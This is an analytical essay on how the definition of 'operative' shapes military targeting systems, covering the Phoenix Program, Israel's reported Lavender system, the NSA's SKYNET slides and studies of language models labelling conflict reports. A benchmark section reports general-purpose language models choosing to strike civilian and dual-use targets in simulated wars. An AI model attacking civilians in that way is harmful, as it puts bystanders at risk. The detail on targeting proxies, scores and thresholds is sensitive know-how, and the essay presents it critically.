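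Quotas also make the program's own statistics hard to interpret. According to the CIA's *Can We 'Neutralize' the VCI?*, people who worked at district level or higher were only an estimated 10% of the infrastructure but about 21% of those neutralized in 1969 and 24% in 1970. These figures depend on the ranks that officials gave to the people they had caught or killed, so the high percentages could mean either that the program was good at finding senior people or that offices under pressure inflated suspects' ranks.

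### People who react to their label

In *Kinds of People* (2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes how people change once experts classify them. His first example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists started to diagnose around 1970 in patients who had two or three personalities. Within a decade patients had 17 on average, and psychiatrists regarded large numbers as a standard symptom. Hacking calls this the "looping effect", in which a classification changes the people it describes and their changes then alter the classification. The effect takes more than a name; in this case, clinics, talk shows and training weekends taught patients and therapists what to expect.

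If an enemy bombs a police force as though it were an army, the officers might stop wearing uniforms, carry heavier weapons or turn to the armed wing for protection. The label "operative" would then fit them better than it did at first, and the next round of data would seem to confirm the original decision. This example is closer to Hacking's than that of fighters who swap phones after learning that analysts look at their contacts, which is ordinary evasion.

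There is little evidence of how often this happens in war. Kalyvas and Kocher's result would have been some evidence, because civilians have a reason to join an insurgency if the innocent are in more danger than the guilty, but that result came from the conversion error. The patients Hacking described also knew their diagnosis, while people under surveillance have to guess the rule from who gets killed. The direction of the effect is uncertain too, since feedback can stabilize a category as well as shift it. *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) takes up this problem in response to Hacking. In practice, a label that was accurate before a bombing campaign may no longer be accurate six months into it.

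### Disputes that more evidence does not end

Some arguments about categories end when people learn more facts or agree on a wording, but the philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that others never end, even though nobody involved is confused. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagines a bowling championship without points or referees, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team excels at speed and another at accuracy, and each team's supporters call it "the champions". All the teams learned the game from the same admired model, whose play combined speed, direction and spin, but nothing about that model settles which matters most. Gallie thought that "art" and "democracy" work like this.

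Membership of an armed group partly fits Gallie's description of an essentially contested concept. The Red Cross and the Pentagon share a model, the soldier in a national army, who fights, obeys orders and draws pay. The Red Cross gives most weight to fighting, while the Pentagon gives more to belonging and obeying. Each knows the other's criteria and argues against them, as Gallie requires. But Gallie also requires the concept to credit someone with a "valued achievement", which "operative" does not do. One could reply that "civilian" and "combatant" carry a judgment too, since they help settle who may be killed, but this stretches the condition a long way. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Pennanen, 2021), a dissertation on the debate since Gallie, partly attributes the conflicting readings of his thesis to its obscurity.

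Gallie considers the objection that the teams are really playing different games under one name. Applied to targeting labels, the objection suggests replacing "operative" with two labels, "fights for the group" and "works for the group", so that analysts would have less to disagree about when they label a clerk. Whether an army may attack people with the second label would still be in dispute, but the dispute would be explicit. Unlike the supporters in Gallie's example, governments can also end an argument by signing a treaty or rewriting a manual, as the Pentagon did in 2023 with the presumption of civilian status. Gallie's account explains why collecting more data on clerks won't resolve the disagreement, but it doesn't rule out settling the definition for a particular system.

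### Critical work on military categories

A smaller literature applies this kind of analysis to war. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman distinguishes how precisely a weapon hits its designated target from how well anyone has established that the target is legitimate. Suchman argues that promoters of military AI treat the first as if it established the second. Bowker and Star use a borrowed phrase for a similar confusion in medical records, "the substitution of precision for validity". The model that applies the payroll definition perfectly is an example of this substitution.

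In *The Image before the Weapon* (2011), political scientist Helen Kinsella traces the distinction between combatant and civilian from medieval Europe to the 1977 protocols. She argues that the distinction has depended on ideas about gender, innocence and civilization, with women and children as the model civilians. Sarah Shoker argues in *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2021) that American forces used sex and age as shortcuts for judging danger, which made men and teenage boys less likely to count as civilians.

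The Vietnam records are consistent with this, but they do not prove it. The government had killed 25% of the male suspects and 6% of the female suspects, and had captured 22% of the men and 57% of the women. Soldiers may have seen men as more dangerous. But women were more common in the logistics sections, where most suspects of either sex were captured, so their jobs may explain part of the gap.

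### Chosen categories and wrong ones

Research of this kind can show that somebody chose a category, and often who chose it and why. That alone is no objection to the category, because people choose all categories. The Red Cross chose the test of continuous combat function, just as somebody in the invented territory chose the payroll as the test, so the objection would apply equally to the narrow definition and the broad one.

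The researchers mostly accept this. Bowker and Star ask what people do with categories and decline to judge whether the categories match reality. Hacking calls deconstruction for its own sake "self-indulgent play" and agrees with Nietzsche that exposing an idea as an illusion is not enough to get rid of it, because someone has to create a replacement.

The history of a category still helps anyone checking it see where mistakes are likely. For example, counts produced under a quota are less trustworthy, and rows from two different worksheets may not be comparable. The history also undermines the defense that a model "found" the operatives, because the model picked out people who resemble those an office had already labelled. To call the label wrong, however, a critic needs a standard from outside the system, such as the legal test, and evidence of how far the labelled people fall short of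 it.

Only measurement, not a history of the Greenbook, can establish how many of the people coded as guerrillas had ever fought, or whether two analysts with the same dossier would have picked the same job from the list of 485. Douglass compared one row with an independent source, a 30-page report on the interrogation of To Van Xiem, a party official in a farmers' association who defected in March 1971. The two records had facts in common. A few hundred such comparisons, on suspects drawn at random, would give a first estimate of the error rate for the job codes. To find out how many of the correctly coded people were lawful targets, researchers would also have to judge each file against a legal test, and they might disagree.

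## How a definition becomes training data or an instruction

Phoenix Program offices applied their codebook to one dossier at a time. In a machine learning system, people apply the definition only to a set of examples, and an algorithm uses those labeled examples to classify everyone else on file.

### Why a model predicts its labels

In the training data, people whom analysts have labelled "operative" get a 1 and everyone else gets a 0. The algorithm adjusts the model's scores to minimize a penalty, commonly the squared difference between a person's score and their label.

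Take all the residents whose recorded features are identical, and suppose that analysts have labelled a share q of them "operative". Nothing in the data distinguishes these people, so they all get the same score, p. The average penalty for the group is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The slope of this expression is 2(p − q), so the penalty is smallest when a resident's score, p, equals q, the share of identical-looking residents whom analysts labelled "operative". Other standard penalties, such as the logarithmic one, give the same result.

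Training pulls each score toward the probability of the recorded label, Y, regardless of what the analysts meant by "operative". This equals the probability of the legal category, Y*, only if Y and Y* are equally common in every group of similar residents. Few residents have identical records, so real models only approximate the probability of Y, but it is still the quantity they are trained to estimate.

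An intelligence service knows only some of an armed group's fighters, so the undiscovered ones are among the negative examples, and the algorithm learns to give low scores to people like them. Wolf describes another problem, in which the targets in the training data mostly belong to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. Even if every label is correct, the model may use ethnicity as a proxy for being a target and flag civilians when a military uses it where targets and civilians both belong to the first group.

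### The reported training of Lavender

The fullest public account of such a system is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by Yuval Abraham. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, and had worked with AI tools that generate targets. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same six accounts.

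According to the officers, the army first changed its policy on who counted as a "human target." In earlier wars, the term meant a senior commander whom the army could kill at home even with civilians nearby, and the list held a few dozen names. After October 7, the army extended the category to every operative of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. Analysts could investigate a few dozen people individually but not tens of thousands. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. added that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war.

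The Israeli army used Lavender to find suspected militants. The software analyzed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. According to Human Rights Watch, Israel had collected some of this data before the war. Developers gave the software information about known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned which features these operatives shared, looked for the same features in the rest of the population, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100. Four officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

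The officers did not list the features, but the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a similar machine in a book published under a pen name in 2021. The book's examples of features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. In the book's plan, people choose the features at first, and the machine later finds more by itself.

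The model learned from operatives Israel already knew about, but the army wanted to find junior operatives it had not tracked. If most of the known operatives were commanders, a high score would mean that someone resembled a commander, and commanders may use their phones quite differently from junior operatives. The developers needed examples of junior operatives, but as The Guardian points out, the published accounts do not specify what data they used.

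A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team had used data on employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. It bothered him that "they used the term 'Hamas operative' loosely" and put civil defence workers in the training set. He said this should worry even someone who thought such people deserved to die, because the software had learned their communication profile and was more likely to pick out other civilians who communicated in the same way.

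B. described a definition that changed during the war. He said the number of names "depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the definition was broad, the machine returned civil defence personnel and police officers, who "don't really endanger soldiers". The "bar" could mean the score threshold or the definition used to label the training data. Lowering the threshold adds names to the list without changing any scores. If the definition is broadened, the developers have to retrain the model, which changes the scores. B. said elsewhere in the interview that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, but he also spoke of a broader definition, so both may have happened.

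Another officer called membership "a vague boundary". He asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary is an operative, and whether a man who used to belong is still one. The Red Cross and American tests differ on the burden of proof for the second question.

The total of 37,000 is weak evidence of how broad the definition was, because a list of plausible length can still contain the wrong people. According to The Guardian, the United States and Israel estimated before the war that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members. Lavender's list was longer, but it also covered Islamic Jihad.

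### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a reply to the Guardian in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". According to the IDF, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

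In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) gives the definition that its intelligence officers must apply. People are lawful targets if they are members of an organized armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", or directly participate in hostilities. A civil defence worker would not normally meet this definition, so the training set the anonymous source described would conflict with the military's own rules. However, the definition does not specify what makes someone a member, and legal tests differ on this point.

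The same statement says the tools rely on intelligence that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized". So even if Lavender predicts nothing, it passes on categories that people assigned earlier. Suppose one office tags everyone on the ministry's payroll "Hamas" and another uses the same tag only for fighters. A database that merges their files will show one tag with two meanings.

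A 2023 talk at a Tel Aviv University conference is hard to reconcile with the denial. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, the head of Unit 8200's AI center, "Colonel Yoav", described a system that locates dangerous people "based on the input of a list of previously incriminated people". The officers say Lavender works this way, but the quoted remark does not name the system, so he may have meant another tool.

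The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that three people familiar with the systems also described a score for how likely someone was to belong to a militant group. Both outlets withheld names, so readers cannot tell whether these people were also Abraham's sources. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' accounts. Wolf uses them as an illustration without assuming they are true. Elliott observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

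| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Lavender exists, holds data on suspected operatives and helps analysts identify them | Undisputed |
| Analysts had already categorized the intelligence it draws on | The IDF's own statement |
| Unit 8200 had a system that finds people from a list of known suspects | Public lecture by a serving officer |
| Lavender scores residents by likely membership | Anonymous sources of +972 Magazine and The Washington Post; the military denies using AI to make such predictions |
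| It marked up to 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers; the military denies that a kill list existed |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One anonymous source |
| The definition of an operative was broader at some times than at others | One anonymous officer, B. |

The two claims that matter most for label definitions have the least support. But the source's argument about communication profiles applies to any model trained this way, whether or not his account of Lavender is right.

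### One feature under two definitions

Suppose the data for the invented territory include one feature, regular phone contact with the administration's offices. Fighters mostly avoid such contact for safety, while employees call work often. A few other residents also have regular contact, perhaps because they supply the offices or are married to someone who works there.

| Group | People | Share with the feature | Number with the feature |
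|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Administration employees | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| Others | 980,000 | 2% | 19,600 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 29,600 |

If analysts label only the fighters "operative", 2,000 of the 29,600 people with the feature (6.8%) are positive examples. If they also label the employees "operative", the number rises to 10,000 (33.8%). A model with only this feature would give those percentages as its scores.

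The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a feature points to a category. It is the share of positives with the feature divided by the share of negatives with it. With fighters alone as positives, 20% of positives have the feature, as do 27,600 of the 990,000 negatives, or 2.8%, so the ratio is about 7. With employees added, half of the 20,000 positives have it and 2% of the negatives do, so the ratio is 25. Multiplying the odds that a random resident is a positive example by this ratio gives the odds for a resident with the feature:

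- Fighters alone: 1/99 × 7.2 = 0.07, or 6.8%
- Fighters and employees: 1/49 × 25 = 0.51, or 33.8%

Nobody's behavior has changed, and only 6.8% of the people with the feature are fighters under either definition. Yet scores have risen fivefold for the 19,600 people who neither fight nor work for the administration. These are the civilians the source on Lavender's training was worried about.

A higher threshold would not necessarily undo this, because a new definition can also change people's ranking. Suppose that 40% of fighters switch off their phones before rocket fire, and that 2% of employees and 2% of others happen to do so at the same times. Of the 23,800 people who switch off their phones then, 16.8% are positive if only fighters count and 17.6% if employees count too. A switched-off phone is therefore more suspicious than a call to the office under the narrow definition (16.8% against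 6.8%), but less suspicious under the broad one (17.6% against 33.8%).

The size of the effect depends on how differently the two groups behave. If only 20% of employees had phone contact with the offices, the same share as fighters, adding employees would raise the likelihood ratio only from about 9 to 10. A real model would also use many more features, and it might learn to recognize fighters and employees as two separate patterns and give high scores to both. That would spare some of the 19,600, but only those whose other data distinguished them from employees.

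### Whether the law is settled before the software

Wolf thinks people probably decided without Lavender's help to treat operatives of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as lawful targets. The reported order of events supports this view, because the army first extended its policy to all ranks and then relied on the software to find the people it covered.

Lawyers approve a phrase such as "Hamas operative", but developers need a 1 or a 0 in every row of the training data. Whoever fills in the row therefore answers a legal question that the phrase leaves open, such as whether a recruiter or a police officer belongs among the positive examples. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues more broadly that AI mechanizes and objectivizes the law of targeting, whose rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are relatively indeterminate. Labelling is a simple example,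 because it turns a standard that lawyers can argue over into numbers.

Whether the legal decision is complete before labelling starts depends on how detailed the lawyers' instructions are. If the lawyers list the roles that count, for example including rocket crews but excluding recruiters and firefighters, labelling mostly means finding out who does what. If they approve only "operatives of the military wing", they leave part of the decision to the people who assemble the training set.

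There is still a good reason to separate the lawyers' decision from the developers', as Wolf does. If lawyers approve attacks only on the military wing, developers who add civil defence workers to the training examples are making a mistake because they depart from that decision. Wolf also argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets extends to the choice of features, so the law still applies after the lawyers hand over their definition.

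### Which choices commanders knew about

Some of the reported choices were deliberate. The army decided to treat junior operatives as human targets, and B. said that thresholds were lowered because superiors shouted for more targets. It is less clear who widened the definition, since B. said only that an operative "was defined more broadly" at times.

Perhaps no commander noticed the choice to use ministry employees as training examples. The source who described it presented it as a loose use of words. Neither +972 Magazine nor The Guardian reports that a commander or lawyer approved it, though one may have done so in a meeting the source did not attend. A commander who was not told would have had little chance of finding out from the output, which showed a name and a rating.

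Former officials told The Washington Post that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but the commander who received the report was further removed from the training data.

Junior officers also made large decisions knowingly. One told +972 Magazine that he had decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked targets to their homes, because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he considered this a serious decision, and said that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

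### Did human analysts do any better?

Intelligence services used vague categories long before they had machine learning, as the Phoenix codebook shows, and a model reproduces any vagueness in its training examples. One former Israeli official told The Washington Post that the idea was to see what happened "if you trained AI to imitate the work of the targeting officer". A model at least applies a category consistently, and B. trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

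The vagueness mattered less when the targets were a few dozen commanders, because a brigade commander is an operative under every definition. Most disputed cases are people in low-ranking or nonmilitary jobs, and the army had to start classifying them when it extended its target list to all ranks. That extension was a policy decision and was not caused by the software, but B.'s account suggests that the army could not have carried it out without the software.

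Earlier procedures also let people argue about doubtful cases. Several sources told The Guardian that in previous wars officers would discuss whether to "incriminate" a person, and that a legal adviser then signed off. According to The Washington Post, analysts needed at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each target before it entered the target bank. A lawyer in such a discussion can ask what a man does for the group. A training set records people's answers to such questions but not their reasons, and a model trained on it classifies new cases without this questioning.

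None of this shows that the older lists were accurate; people, after all, compiled the Phoenix list.

Analysts who work together share understandings that they never write down. *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs* (2024) reports adapting a set of category descriptions, written for human readers, for a GPT model. The model needed more precise descriptions than the human coders did, because they had also learned the categories from discussions and spoken instructions. Rewriting the descriptions exposed rules that the researchers had followed but never stated.

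### Definitions in prompts

Language models can label cases without a training set being assembled first. An analyst writes a prompt containing the categories, their definitions and a document such as an intercepted message, and the model returns a label. The definition is again in plain words, as in older rule-based software, and an analyst can change it in a minute.

The model may not follow the definition, because it has already learned from its training text how people use words such as "operative", which journalists often apply to fundraisers and spokesmen as well as fighters. It can also misread the documents. The Washington Post reported that Hamas members often used "batikh", Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and that earlier Israeli software could not tell these conversations from ones about fruit. Unit 8200 has since trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian calls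 and text messages so that it understands spoken Arabic, according to The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. The military declined to answer questions about the model.

The best evidence on whether models follow written definitions comes from political science, where researchers sort news reports into types of conflict. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on reports in which one party does something to another. The models had to assign each report to one of 15 categories, some separated by fine distinctions. For example, a prisoner who announces a hunger strike is making a threat, one who carries it out is protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations is yielding.

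Fuller definitions raised the models' average score, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight. The score was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. But when He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the fullest version without changing any definitions, 21.2% of the answers changed on a subset of 312 cases. The earlier study *Codebook LLMs* (2024) also found that all the models it tested were sensitive to the order of categories.

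In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a category's definition or its name determines a model's answer. They shuffled the definitions so that each had the wrong name. A model that follows the prompt should use the names in their new senses, while one that relies on the words' usual meanings will ignore the change. They tried ten shuffles on 1,000 documents from each of three collections, using the small open model Mistral-7B.

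| Documents | Followed the new definition | Kept the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% |
| Party platforms | 3% | 30% |

Most of the remaining answers matched neither meaning, so the shuffled definitions often confused the model rather than simply having no effect.

Mishra and colleagues also trained Mistral and a small Llama model further on documents that people had labelled under the original definitions. This made both models stick to the original meanings more often in all three collections, by 5 to 29 percentage points. It reliably increased their use of the new definitions in only one of six cases, by 2 points. Worked examples in the prompt had more influence. When the researchers relabelled the examples to match the new definitions, the models followed those definitions much more often.

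This suggests that a targeting office could narrow its written definition of "operative" and see little change in the labels, particularly if it had trained the model on files from before the revision. It would also need to relabel the old examples. But the experiment swapped the meanings of "assassination" and "terrorism", which contradicts ordinary usage. Excluding clerks from "operative" only narrows the term, so a model may apply that change more reliably. If it failed to, the error would be harder to spot because the labels for fighters would still be right. The models in these studies are also much weaker than the best ones of 2026, which may follow definitions more faithfully.

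### A benchmark of civilian and dual-use targeting

Militaries are also interested in language models that propose actions. One Pentagon project, Thunderforge, aims to use them to draft operations plans. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how often Meta's LLaMA-3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-2.5, all general-purpose models, chose to attack civilian targets in a simulated air war. Stronger models have since succeeded all three.

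Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, each country could take three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to launching strikes. Fifteen were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. "Dual-use" meant infrastructure with both civilian and military functions, such as bridges and power plants. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

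| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and choosing at random would have produced 42 civilian strikes. By that standard, all three models mostly avoided civilian strikes, but none did so reliably. The difference in civilian strikes was statistically significant only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and the models did not differ significantly on dual-use strikes. Strikes on civilian and dual-use targets also became more harmful as the simulations went on. Drinkall used past attacks to assign each of these targets an expected number of civilian deaths, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first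 four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged the models to attack. The study had no human comparison group, and it tested ready-made models, not versions that a military had adapted.

Drinkall sorted the targets beforehand, so the models did not have to classify them. The results therefore show which targets the models chose, not whether they could have told a civilian object from a military objective. The sorting is also debatable. Drinkall notes that the law has no "dual-use" category, since an object either is a military objective or is not, so the dual-use figures may include both lawful and unlawful strikes. The list counts a commercial airport as civilian and a railway station as dual-use, although armies use both. Moving the airport to the dual-use category would lower the civilian count for any model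 that had bombed one.

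## How proxies, thresholds and human review move the boundary in use

A military can change who is on its target list without rewriting its definition of "operative". The list also depends on the observable features that stand in for membership, the score at which a person is listed, and what reviewers check before they accept a recommendation.

### Adding up weak proxies

A proxy can mislead even when the software detects it correctly, because the proxy does not itself make someone a lawful target. For example, a man may have changed his phone three times this year and have nothing to do with any armed group.

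Where fighters wear no uniform, a military usually has to combine several weak proxies. In Wolf's example with ten proxies, a person who shows one of them is only slightly more likely than others to be a target, but a person who shows all ten has a 90% probability of being a target. With nine, the probability is 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing. Some features lower the probability. In the same example, being female reduces it from 90% to 0.1%.

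Likelihood ratios explain how weak evidence can add up this far. Suppose that in the invented territory 60% of fighters and 30% of everyone else show each of ten proxies, and that the proxies occur independently within each group. Each proxy then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so each one a person shows doubles the odds that they are a fighter. Fighters are 1% of adults, so the odds start at 1 to 99. One proxy raises them to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%. All ten raise them to 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%.

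But hardly any fighters show all ten:

| Proxies required | Fighters listed | Non-fighters listed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 60 | 6 | 91% |
| At least 9 | 464 | 142 | 77% |
| At least 8 | 1,673 | 1,574 | 52% |
| At least 7 | 3,823 | 10,486 | 27% |

To find more than a few dozen of the 10,000 fighters, a military has to include people who match less well, and the list then quickly fills with non-fighters because there are so many of them.

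The 91% also depends on the proxies being independent. Suppose the ten proxies are really five facts, each recorded twice, as when changing phones and changing SIM cards are counted separately. The odds double only five times, to 32 to 99, and someone who shows all ten has a 24% probability of being a fighter. An analyst who multiplied all ten ratios would still report 91%. A learning algorithm can discover such overlaps, but only if it has enough known cases.

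### The search for couriers in Pakistan

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had seven known cases when it tried to find al-Qaeda couriers through their phones. *SKYNET* (2015), a set of NSA slides dated June 2012 and leaked by Edward Snowden, describes the method. The slides are old, and no evidence shows that current systems work the same way, but few other documents of this kind give error rates.

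The seven couriers worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. To find phones that "behave similarly" among about 55 million in Pakistan, the analysts computed 80 features of each phone's calls and movements. Another presentation, described by The Intercept (2015), mentions taking overnight trips, visiting airports, frequently changing SIM cards or handsets, and using a phone only to receive calls. A person can do any of these things without being a courier, let alone a lawful target.

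The analysts tested each model by training it on six of the seven couriers and checking how high it ranked the seventh among 100,000 random phones. They repeated this for each courier and assumed none of the random phones belonged to a target. Their first model measured how close a phone was to the couriers' average. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, it flagged 20% of the random phones, or 43% in another version. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, flagged 0.18%.

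The analysts then looked for more training examples. They searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in the matching reports and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these additions, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

The additions also changed the label definition. A positive example could now be any phone that appeared in a report about couriers and had moved in a way that interested an analyst, whether or not it belonged to a known courier. The model also measured travel, so the analysts had partly chosen the new examples for the pattern they wanted it to find. It is unclear from the slides whether they also tested the model on the new examples. If they did, part of the improvement was circular. Another measure, the average of one divided by each courier's place in the ranking, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

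In 2016 Grothoff and Porup argued in the Ars Technica article *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* that the results were far less impressive than they looked. Their article prompted several others. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out that 0.18% of 55 million phones is about 99,000. At 0.008%, the figure is 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, but if there had been 1,000, the first random forest would have found 500 of them among 99,500 flagged phones, a precision of 0.5%. The second would have had a precision of about 10%.

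Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the method "ridiculously optimistic", according to *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016). In Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, he objects that there were very few known terrorists to learn from, and that the test would be worthless if the agency had trained and tested on the same records. The second objection does not apply to the experiment with the seven couriers, because the analysts held out each one in turn, but the first does. Missing half the couriers means finding three or four, and 0.008% of 100,000 phones is eight phones. One courier with unusual habits could have changed the result a great deal.

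The figure of 99,000 assumes that the agency would treat every phone above that threshold as suspicious. In practice, the analysts examined the 500 phones with the highest scores, less than a thousandth of one percent of the total. The agency was already monitoring 21 of them, when chance would have produced fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". But this test compares the model's selections with the agency's earlier choices of whom to watch, and the agency watched many kinds of people besides couriers. The part of the list that The Intercept could see included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

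The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast, so the model may have correctly matched his phone's movements to a courier's, and the mistake would be inferring his role from them.

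Zaidan already had a number on an American watch list, and his al-Qaeda label did not come from the model. The analysts presented his high score as an example of what the program could do. If his contacts with al-Qaeda had put him on the list, they would have produced both the old label and the new score, so the agreement between the two would not confirm either one. The agency declined to explain the listing.

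It is unknown whether anyone died because of these scores. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he did not name this program. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that the program selected targets by itself, and more likely that metadata was one of several sources available to analysts and commanders. The headline about thousands of deaths therefore goes well beyond the evidence. The article still raises the concern that such scores could shift the legal test from what a person does to whom they contact and where they go, and that an agency that has invested heavily in finding targets may have much less to help it recognize civilians.

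### What a threshold implies about mistakes

The slides report results at the threshold that misses half the couriers. That threshold is convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't justify acting on a particular phone. Decision theory provides a rule for choosing a threshold if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the people who score 0.7 belong to the category.

Let C_FP be the cost of recommending someone who does not belong to the category (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing someone who does (a false negative). Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If a person belongs to the category with probability p, recommending them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving them off the list has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Recommending costs less when

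(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold, t:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The same equation also gives the ratio C_FP / C_FN implied by a threshold t, which is t / (1 − t). An officer who sets the threshold at 0.9 acts as if a wrong recommendation were 9 times as bad as a missed target. At 0.7 the ratio is 2.3, and at 0.5 the two mistakes count equally. Any threshold on a calibrated score implies such a ratio, even if the officer has never thought about it.

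Assuming that correct decisions cause no harm is unrealistic when a strike hits a family home. If each strike also does harm B to bystanders, whether or not the target is correct, the threshold rises to (C_FP + B) / (C_FP + C_FN). If B is as large as C_FN, the threshold reaches 1 and no score is high enough. Two officers told +972 Magazine that early in the Gaza war the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. Under that policy, B could be large even when the recommendation was correct.

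The formula shows what a threshold implies but not whether it is lawful. Wolf argues that the duty to verify targets requires a military to take a precaution, such as raising a threshold, when the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. But Wolf adds that the benefit and disadvantage need not balance in the way the law's proportionality test demands, and that a method with an extremely high rate of false positives may amount to an indiscriminate attack. The law therefore rules out some thresholds without specifying a number.

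The ratio also depends on the definition behind the score. Suppose a model trained on the payroll definition gives a group of residents a calibrated score of 0.9, and that 60% of them are fighters, 30% are employees of the administration and 10% are neither. An officer who thinks a wrong recommendation is 9 times as bad as a missed target can justify recommending them all on that score. But if only fighters are lawful targets, the relevant probability is 0.6, and recommending them makes sense only if the officer thinks a wrong recommendation is at most 1.5 times as bad as a missed target.

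### Lavender's threshold

In his 2023 lecture, Unit 8200's "Colonel Yoav" said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," according to +972 Magazine. He stressed that people make the final decisions. According to B., officers lowered the threshold during the war on days when targets ran short.

If the ratings had been calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.9 would have implied that killing the wrong person was 9 times as bad as missing a real target. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would have cut that ratio to 2.3, even though a shortage of targets does not make that mistake any less bad. (Both thresholds are invented, since the real ones are secret.)

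Lowering the cutoff on days with spare aircraft may be defensible. An air force that can strike only 100 targets a day will start with the highest ratings and may never get down to the threshold that the formula gives. With more aircraft, it can go further down the list without valuing anyone's life differently, as long as it stops at that threshold. B. described pressure for more targets and mentioned no such limit.

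The formula cannot reveal the army's real priorities anyway, because Lavender's rating is not known to be a calibrated probability. Wolf suggests that the 1-to-100 scale may have measured how many of the incriminating features a person showed. A rating of 80 could then mean an 80%, 30% or 5% chance that the person was a militant. To find out, the army would have had to investigate a sample of people with ratings near 80 and count the militants, then do the same at other ratings.

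In the only reported check of Lavender's accuracy, according to the officers, intelligence staff manually examined a random sample of several hundred people it had selected, about two weeks into the war. They found it 90% accurate, and the army then approved sweeping use of its lists. A sample that size can estimate the precision of one list to within a few percentage points. But 90% is an average over everyone on the list, and people just above the threshold are presumably less likely to be militants than those at the top. Each time officers lowered the threshold, they added people whose scores were below the range the sample had covered.

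It is also unclear what the 90% measured. +972 Magazine first describes it as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and later reports that the other 10% were not members of the military wing. A policeman employed by the Hamas government might count as affiliated without belonging to the military wing. If the checkers checked for affiliation, the share of people on the list who belonged to the military wing could have been well below 90%.

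### The reported 20-second check

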